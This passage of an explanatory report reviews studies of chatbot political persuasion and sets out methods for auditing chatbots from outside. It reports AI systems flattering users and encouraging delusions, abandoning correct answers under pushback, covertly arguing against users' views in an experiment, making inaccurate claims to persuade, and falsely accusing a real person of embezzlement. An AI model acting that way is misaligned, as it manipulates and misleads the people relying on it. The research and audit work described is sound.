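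Some officials have tried to act against chatbots directly. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on a state law against deceiving consumers. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a company that changed it to satisfy a prosecutor would be giving users the prosecutor's opinion without telling them.

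## Does tailoring an answer to one person increase its influence?

A chatbot could take votes away from the candidate for the state senate in two ways. It could give every voter the same account of the race and leave out her eight years on the school board, or it could use what it knows about each voter to pick the argument most likely to turn that person against her. The Council of Europe's warning about an "audience of one" is mainly about this kind of tailoring. In experiments, personal data has added little to the influence of a chatbot that argues well with everybody, even though tailoring sounds like the greater danger.

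### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher asks people how strongly they support a cap on rents, from 0 to 100, after they have talked to a chatbot. People who chatted about gardening average 50. People whose chatbot argued for the cap without knowing anything about them average 58. People whose chatbot also had their age, job and politics average 59. These numbers are invented, but they show how to separate the effects:

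Persuasive conversation: 58 − 50 = 8 points

Tailoring: 59 − 58 = 1 point

Anyone who compared the tailored conversation only with the chat about gardening would get 9 points, and might credit tailoring with all of them.

A service needs no personal data to give everybody the same slant. If the company told its chatbot to favour the rent cap, every user who discussed rents would get the 8-point push. A service could also use personal data to decide which side to argue for each user, as in the example of the 1,000 voters in the state senate race. Many users might then change their minds while the average stayed at 50.

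### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of conversation and tailoring. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. The statements covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The researchers told each model which side to argue and compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

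A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The models' instructions made a large difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.34 points, while those told to use facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Instructions based on psychological techniques were less effective, and some, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

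Post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training on text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two openly available Llama models, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Commercial models started at 9.8 points and gained only 0.63.

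Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of tailoring. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations labelled with the participants' views and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. They also used the same information to train the model that chose between possible replies. Averaged over all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an untailored effect of 8.5:

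0.43 / 8.5 ≈ 5%

The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so tailoring probably has an effect, but no method added more than one point.

Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same argument. If a statistic about hospital waiting times changes the views of a retired nurse and a young builder by about the same amount, information about which of them is reading adds little to the chatbot's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that people's responses vary only a little.

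The untailored chatbots could still read what participants typed and answer their objections, so the 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing something about a person in advance, not the benefit of adapting during the conversation. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and none had access to months of stored conversations.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers also used a language model to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But telling the models to use facts, which made them more persuasive, also made them less accurate. For a March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under this one. When told to use facts, that release made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, so roughly nine or ten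 of them would have been wrong.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but persuaded people no better. More probably, a model that makes many factual claims runs out of accurate ones, and people respond to the quantity.

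In a private conversation only the user could catch these errors, and Pew's browsing data suggest that few users would check.

### Why an earlier study seemed to disagree

Much of the concern about tailored persuasion rests on a smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people held online debates of about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

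The best-known result is that GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. The comparison was with debates between two people who had no information about each other, so the figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by an estimated 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing one by the other isolates tailoring:

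1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Tailoring therefore raised the odds by about 49%, which is still large but very uncertain because there were only about 150 debates of each kind. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%, so the study doesn't establish that tailoring helped GPT-4.

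Researchers still misread the 81.2% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), for example, gives it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and cites it as part of a consensus that tailoring is decisive.

When compared correctly, the two studies are compatible. The debate results are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one, and the effect in the larger experiment is near the bottom of that range. The debate format may also have made tailoring more effective. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and its choice of a single argument may have mattered more. Participants also had to defend a randomly assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions in every kind of debate except those in which GPT-4 tailored its arguments.

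### Tailored messages against generic ones

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic messages. According to Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, nearly 3,700 American adults took part in two experiments, one about immigration and the other about what schools teach. Some participants read a paragraph making the strongest general case against their view. Others read one that the model wrote for them using demographic details they had supplied. Two other groups had a conversation, either a debate or an interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to reconsider.

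Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither the tailored paragraph nor the conversations did better than the generic paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, had found a clear advantage for conversation. The results probably differ because Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments the same in every condition and changed only the presentation. If conversation persuades mainly by supplying more facts, holding the facts constant would remove most of its advantage.

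An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and untailored messages. Critics warned against treating this as proof that tailoring can't work, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They expected stronger models or other methods to show some advantage, as the larger experiment later did.

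Some studies that support tailoring measured something other than a change of opinion. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give more money to the politicians who used them. But Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, point out that people can rate a message more highly without changing their minds. For example, a voter may enjoy a speech that reflects her values but still oppose the tax it recommends.

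Tailoring can also backfire when it relies on wrong information about the person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A chatbot that remembers a user as a vegan because she once asked for a vegan recipe for a friend could make the same mistake.

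### Votes and petitions

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on an opinion scale, which does not mean that 3.9% of them would have switched their vote. The result measures the effect of a persuasive conversation and is not evidence that tailoring adds anything.

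Chatbots can now outperform campaign advertising in surveys. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. A short video by a human advocate raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Instructing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to use facts made it less persuasive, although the same instruction had worked very well for Hackenburg and colleagues. Different services could therefore influence their users to quite different degrees even without tailoring.

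Changing what people do may require different methods from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and instructing the model to use facts was the least effective of the eight strategies tested for getting signatures. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who already did.

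This limits what the 5% estimate can show. The estimate concerns opinions, but tailoring might have more effect on whether a sympathetic person acts. A chatbot that knows a user supports a candidate, dislikes queues and has Tuesday mornings free could give her a practical reason to vote.

### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political question with a chatbot. Few people do this on their own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of them, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. People who raise politics are probably more interested in it than most,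 and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

Most experiments also measure opinion immediately after the conversation, before the effect can fade. During a real campaign, voters would hear from the other side too, and they may come to distrust a chatbot that keeps taking sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased.

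Everyday influence could also be stronger because people know and may trust the chatbot they use every day, it may remember them, and it can return to a subject for months. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested some of this in *Tailored to you* (2026). For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a questionnaire, or one with no personal information. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use, with or without tailoring. Tailoring did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The study did not test political persuasion, and it lasted only five days, whereas people may use one service for years.

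### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran a much longer test. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of the commercial services, and recruited registered voters in three US states. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, and many supplied a summary from their previous chatbot to give the new one information about their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups.

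For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or savings. The other participants used an ordinary version for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

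Velez and colleagues measured changes in opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

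Part of the reason was a lack of opportunity. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group that was meant to hear about it. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about

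0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention was probably too brief to change many minds. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation with hidden persuasion and 212 per open conversation.

Users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This gives some support to Zhang's argument that competition can discipline a provider. But they trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the researchers were paying them to use it.

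The experiment did not compare tailored arguments with generic ones, since the chatbot used each person's views mainly to decide which side to argue. But a smaller test in the third week, before the main experiment, measured the effect of an untailored slant. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a positive view with some of them and gave the rest a balanced account. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. It had about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. The main difference seems to be that these users were discussing the subject.

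### A small shift in a close vote

Even a small average effect could change the result of a close vote. Suppose that a million people vote on a proposal to build a tram line, and that without any influence from AI it would lose by 503,000 votes to 497,000. Of these voters, 400,000 discuss it with the same answer service, which favours the tram. Its slant raises support among them by one percentage point:

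400,000 × 1/100 = 4,000 votes

The proposal now wins by 501,000 to 499,000. If the original margin had been 20,000 votes instead of 6,000, the slant would not have changed the outcome.

All the figures are invented, and reaching 400,000 voters is a generous assumption because people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. The calculation also assumes that the service changes votes, but a one-point shift on a 0 to 100 opinion scale need not change one vote in 100. For example, a woman whose support for the tram rises from 70 to 71 was going to vote for it anyway.

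If tailoring made the service 5% more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate suggests, it would add

4,000 × 5/100 = 200 votes

The common slant decides this election, and tailoring would change the result only if the vote were closer still. The slant would have much less effect if voters used several services that leaned in different directions. One provider with half the market is therefore a greater risk than several smaller ones that are just as biased.

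### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In most of the experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations without that instruction. They took 40 questions from Reddit on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and used them to generate 6,000 conversations with five AI models. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. For comparison, the researchers told the five models to be persuasive in some of the conversations. Another language model then labelled each reply using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

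The models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, even though they had not been told to persuade. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting information to emphasise one side of it), in 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement. Of 372 popular comments people had written under the same Reddit questions, 63.4% contained a technique, and only 22.6% appealed to logic.

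The near-perfect rate is less alarming than it looks, because almost any helpful reply will contain at least one of the 40 techniques on the list. For example, a good answer to a student who asks why the sky is blue gives reasons, and it would be odd to object to that as persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message changed anyone's mind. The figures for rare techniques also deserve less confidence, because two human annotators agreed much less when every technique counted equally than when the common ones dominated.

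The mix of persuasive techniques changed considerably with the topic and the model but hardly at all with the user's style. Alibaba's Qwen3 offered more affirmation and encouragement than the other models, and Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence. This suggests that a chatbot persuades all its users in largely the same way, though the simulated users varied in how they wrote and had no stored history for the models to use.

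The audit did not measure which side the replies favoured. A model's answers about immigration could all appeal to logic and still favour higher immigration, lower immigration or neither. To find a slant, a tester has to record which side the arguments support and what they leave out.

### What a small effect means for audits

A tester using an ordinary account can find a slant that appears in many users' answers. If a service leaves a candidate's school board experience out of 30% of its answers, a tester who asks the same question 200 times should see the omission about 60 times. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this happened to so many users that it was hard to miss.

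Tailored answers multiply the work. Suppose a service adjusts its answers to the six personal details that Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4, and that a tester sorts people into two genders, five age groups, five ethnic groups, four levels of education, four kinds of employment and three political affiliations:

2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 profiles

Collecting 200 replies for each of 2,400 user profiles would take 480,000 replies per question. A service that draws on years of conversations could treat almost every user as a separate profile.

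If tailoring adds only about 5% to a chatbot's persuasive power, a tester with a limited budget should look for common slants first, because these are much cheaper to find and probably account for most of the influence on public opinion. Velez and colleagues are also optimistic about outside testing, because hidden persuasion has to appear in the text of the answers.

The 5% estimate covers only the choice of arguments for a given side, not the use of personal data to decide whom to persuade. Suppose a chatbot gives all undecided voters in one district the same slanted description of the race and gives everyone else balanced answers. The description does not need to be tailored to each voter to have its full effect on those who read it. A tester using an account with no personal data would see only the balanced answers.

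Similarly, the chatbot in the hidden persuasion experiment argued for basic income with some users and against it with others. A tester who averaged its answers across all users could have found little overall slant. Comparing two accounts whose users differed only in their view of basic income would have been a better test.

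## Auditing from outside with test questions and simulated users

People without access to a provider's systems can still test an answer service by asking it questions and scoring the replies. Such an audit can find errors that would otherwise go unreported, because it does not require a victim to complain or the provider to open its records.

### How an outside audit works

Suppose an election charity wants to know how often a chatbot gives people the wrong deadline for registering to vote. It starts by choosing questions like those voters ask. One voter asks whether she can still register after moving house last week, and another, who wrongly believes he has missed the deadline, asks why. Few simply type "What is the registration deadline?" The charity could collect real wordings from its helpline. It should write down the correct answers before it sees any replies, so that a fluent reply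 doesn't influence what it counts as correct.

The charity then needs simulated users, which are invented profiles run by a person or a program. To find out whether answers vary with age, it could set up two accounts that are identical except that one user has mentioned being 19 and the other 70.

Each simulated user asks each question many times, always in a new chat so that earlier messages don't affect the reply. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times, using several accounts, a fresh browser profile for each trial and no stored memory. They sent each question to all the systems within seconds of each other, so that a model update halfway through could not explain a difference.

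Replies are easier to score when there is a correct answer than when the scorer has to judge tone. Wang and colleagues used software to mark the replies, and people who checked 1,280 of the results agreed with 98.7% of them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, two research assistants graded how far ChatGPT flattered users or encouraged their delusions, and the correlation between their grades for individual behaviours was only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

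A test that scores only facts can also miss what is wrong with an answer. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right and still lend support to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement. Other testers look at the sources chatbots use. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots giving users material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026).

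Suppose the charity asks 30 questions 20 times each and finds the wrong deadline in 24 of the 600 replies:

24 / 600 = 4%

If the replies are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 5.6%. But the charity should check which questions produced the errors. If 20 of the 24 came from one question, the chatbot got that question wrong every time and nearly always got the others right. The interval would then be a poor guide to how the chatbot would do on 30 new questions.

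The result also goes out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same named version of ChatGPT two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed. The charity would have to repeat its test after every announced update, and occasionally in between, because providers also change models without announcing it.

### How many answers a tester needs

A rare error is hard to find however carefully the tester works. If an error occurs with probability p in each answer, the chance that one answer is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore

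1 − (1 − p)^n

For an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, 200 answers give only a 2% chance of seeing it. Even 10,000 answers give a 63% chance, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

The last column of the table applies the same standard separately to each of the 2,400 user profiles that six personal details can produce.

| How often the error occurs | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Answers needed across 2,400 profiles |
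|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | about 70,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 720,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 7.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 72 million |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a tester needs a number of answers equal to about three divided by the error rate. If she finds no errors in 30,000 answers, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000.

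Collecting 30,000 answers from a consumer product is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid setting off the providers' defences against bots. At that pace, which is 1,200 questions a day, the job would take

30,000 / 1,200 = 25 days

On average, 30,000 answers would contain three errors, which someone would then have to find. An automatic scorer that wrongly flagged only 1% of the correct answers would add about 300 false alarms, and people would have to check them all.

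### The broadcasters' test of news answers

In the best-known outside audit of news answers, hundreds of journalists did the scoring. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that they put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search service, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They took the questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

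The 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which service had written them. They rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a point of view missing from its source. A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect, as when an inaccuracy could mislead the reader.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other services ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

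The 20% figure for accuracy is a better measure of how often readers might come away with a false belief, since an answer can be true and still cite the wrong page. But any average depends heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

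The broadcasters tried to reproduce what ordinary users see by choosing free versions and default settings. But they also asked the services to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally blocked AI services from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Hiding the names of the services made the comparison fairer, but journalists could still have been strict with all four.

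In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier round it published in February 2025. The services had probably improved, but some of the fall may reflect easier questions. The second round needed more planning, so it included fewer fast-moving stories, which these services handle badly.

OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT by the time the results came out in October 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat by early December 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still cites the 45% figure.

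The number of journalists needed is one obstacle to repeating the study. The journalists scored about 11 answers each, counting 353 answers to extra questions about local and national news. At that workload, scoring 30,000 answers would take about 2,700 journalists.

### Simulated users run by AI

None of the broadcasters' tests involved a user with a history. A program can give an account a history by following a script, but scripted users tend to behave predictably. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model run the accounts instead, though they tested the social network X rather than a chatbot.

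Researchers wrote 14 personas using census data and a survey-based classification of American political views, and created 80 accounts for each. Over 24 days from the US election of November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the posts that X showed each account and decided, in character, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Together, the 1,120 accounts viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

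Within each persona, a quarter of the accounts served as a baseline. Each of the others differed from the baseline in one signal that X could see or guess: a birth date, a name suggesting a different gender, or a location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same. If two progressive accounts with birth dates that made them 25 and 55 behaved alike but saw different posts, age was the likely reason. In a study of real people, older users might also behave differently, which would make the effects of age and behavior hard to separate.

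X's recommended feed contained 39% more toxic posts than its chronological feed of accounts the user followed. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. Age, gender and location had almost no effect when Morosini and colleagues averaged across all the personas. But changing the same trait could have opposite effects on different personas' feeds. Of 252 estimates, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. With only 20 accounts in each group, these results are stronger evidence that differences exist than of which personas they affect.

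Opposite slants in a chatbot's answers could cancel out in the same way. The design should carry over fairly well to chatbots. A language model could hold the same conversations from two accounts that gave different ages, then ask about pensions from each account. It would be harder to keep the two simulated users' behaviour alike, because each chatbot reply would influence what the user typed next.

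### A crowd that ranks biases

Auditors tend to test the situations that already worry them, such as hiring. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday life. They took activities from a government survey of how Americans spend their time and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turn each into a choice between two reasonable actions. The same model then made each choice while playing invented characters of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters in each group.

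The atlas contains 506 cases in which the groups chose differently. In one, 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. When the researchers repeated 306 of the cases with Google's and Alibaba's models, the groups' choices fell in the same order in 93% and 94% of cases, respectively.

The crowd's job was to decide which of these cases deserved attention, not to find them. In 8,010 side-by-side comparisons, 500 American adults picked the case that should have priority for review. They agreed on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, but their combined votes did separate some high-priority cases from low-priority ones. They were more concerned when every character in a group made the same choice and when the stakes were high.

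The participants also overlooked stereotypes they found believable. In one case, every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag, yet the crowd ranked that case 276th of 306. One participant thought women were more attentive to children, and so doubted a result in which male characters called caregivers more often than female characters did.

The atlas does not show how common bias is, because the researchers kept generating new scenarios when the first ones produced no difference. They also tested models playing characters in hypothetical situations, and a model pretending to be a conservative voter may behave quite differently from a chatbot answering a real one. For an audit of private answers, the atlas is mainly useful for choosing questions. It includes topics, such as census forms, that someone testing whether a chatbot tailors its advice by politics might not have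 thought to ask about.

### Sharing counts instead of questions

The most realistic test questions are often confidential. A hospital can't give a central auditor the questions its patients ask, and neither can an advice charity that hears from tenants. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that each organisation query the model with its own questions and share only four counts: the questions it asked about each of two groups and the positive decisions each group received.

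Adding up everybody's numbers gives the difference in treatment:

a/A − b/B

Here A and B are the total numbers of questions about the two groups, and a and b are the numbers of positive decisions. The result is the same as if one auditor had held all the questions. Averaging each organisation's own result would be less reliable, because an organisation with an unusual set of questions can find a gap in the wrong direction.

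Biswas and colleagues tested two small, openly available models that sorted text into categories, not chatbots writing replies. One was an Alibaba model that decided whether online comments were toxic. It flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims:

20.8% − 43.6% = −22.8 percentage points

The scheme's weakness is that nobody can check anyone else's numbers. In a simulated audit with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones could invent enough results to bring this gap below five points, the researchers' threshold for calling a model fair.

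A defence called Auditopus divides the audit into rounds and compares each participant's new numbers with its own earlier ones. An honest participant keeps drawing from the same set of questions, so its results stay fairly stable. A dishonest one has to keep changing its numbers to cancel out what the others report, and the system gives less weight to numbers that vary widely. In tests with a Meta model that guessed people's occupations, dishonest participants made an unfair model look fair in 97% of audits without the defence and in 3% with it. The defence's failures all involved a model only slightly over the limit. A participant who reported the same false numbers from the first round might be harder to catch.

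Pooling answers from many organisations could make rare chatbot errors easier to find. If 100 organisations each collected 300 answers, they would together have the 30,000 needed to detect an error that occurs once in 10,000. They would first have to record whether each answer contained the error, such as a wrong deadline, and all define that error the same way.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

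Most audits test a model through an application programming interface (API) instead of the company's app or website. AI companies sell API access so that developers' software can send questions straight to a model. A tester can collect thousands of answers this way quickly and cheaply, but they may not be the answers that ordinary users see, because the consumer product adds its own hidden instructions, filters and other features.

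Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues gave seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the API and the website, using nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and were somewhat more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding the products' hidden instructions, as far as outsiders know them, to the API and adjusting its settings did not reliably remove the gap.

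Even this comparison tested a simplified product, because the researchers switched off memory and web search, or asked Gemini not to search, to make the two versions comparable. Providers also don't disclose exactly which model answers on the website, so some of the gap could come from a different model.

The difference between the API and the website can change direction, so a tester cannot correct for using the API simply by subtracting 3.4 points. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to play people with delusions or conspiracy theories in 56 conversations with ChatGPT. With the older GPT-4o, the API version flattered users, encouraged their delusions or gave harmful advice nearly twice as much as the website did. With GPT-5, the website did somewhat worse than the API.

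### Long conversations and stored memory

A chatbot may give a correct first answer and then abandon it. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) describes a report that found chatbots backed down on climate change when users disagreed with them. The broadcasters asked only one question per chat, so their scores could not reflect this problem. The EBU and BBC do, however, list excessive sensitivity to the user's wording, including flattery, among the errors to look for.

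Kirgis and colleagues continued each conversation for 20 turns and found that totals could hide changes along the way. The two models on the ChatGPT website referred users to outside help about equally often, but at different points. GPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn. The timing of that advice matters for a user in a crisis.

Longer tests take a lot of work, particularly on the consumer product, where research assistants had to copy messages between the simulated user and the ChatGPT website by hand. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used an automated system to test nine models with simulated users of varying vulnerability and intent, but it reached them through an API. Extending shorter conversations to ten turns made little difference to its results, though this doesn't show how chatbots behave with people who talk to them for months.

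Stored memory is even harder to test, because the APIs do not include it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes an audit of memory in five commercial services, including Gemini and Replika, through their ordinary websites. The researchers created accounts, gave them histories in two ways and compared three memory settings. A person had to log in to each account and pass the security checks before software could open chats and record the replies. On Replika, the software had to type one character at a time. This method is practical for a few dozen accounts, but not for 2,400 profiles.

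Simulated users also differ most from real ones in what the chatbot remembers about them. A three-week-old test account has no stored conversations about a divorce, a diagnosis and two job changes, as a real user's account might. The simulated users in the audit of spontaneous persuasion had no stored histories. An outside auditor could recruit volunteers with old accounts, but the people with the most sensitive histories are probably the least likely to volunteer.

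### People nobody thought to ask about

False statements about individuals are the hardest errors for an outside audit to find, because a tester cannot list everyone a chatbot might accuse of a crime as she could list election deadlines. If a chatbot falsely accuses a person in one of every 10,000 answers about them, a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it. Doing this for everyone in a small village of 1,000 people would take about 30 million answers.

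A tester would also have to ask the right question. ChatGPT made the accusation against Mark Walters when Fred Riehl asked only about a lawsuit. A tester could have typed "Who is Mark Walters?" 30,000 times without seeing it. Even Riehl's prompts did not produce it again the next day.

The same test would still have exposed the underlying fault. Anyone who gave that version of ChatGPT the web addresses of 100 court documents would probably have discovered within an afternoon that it invented lawsuits, and OpenAI could have used the result to make the model decline such requests. But the tester could not have known that one of the invented lawsuits, in a stranger's conversation, accused Walters of embezzlement.

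## Auditing from records of real conversations

Conversation logs can contain failures that no outside tester would have thought to look for. OpenAI's servers, for example, held the conversation in which ChatGPT accused Mark Walters of embezzlement. Logs also contain the years of personal history that simulated users lack. Outsiders can learn from these records if users donate them, if the provider studies them and publishes the results, or if a court or regulator orders the provider to open them.

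### Conversations that users donate

WildChat, the best-known public collection, came out in 2024. Researchers at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions had set up a website where people could use OpenAI's models for free if they let the researchers publish their conversations. The researchers collected about a million conversations from more than 200,000 internet addresses and used software to remove names and other personal details.

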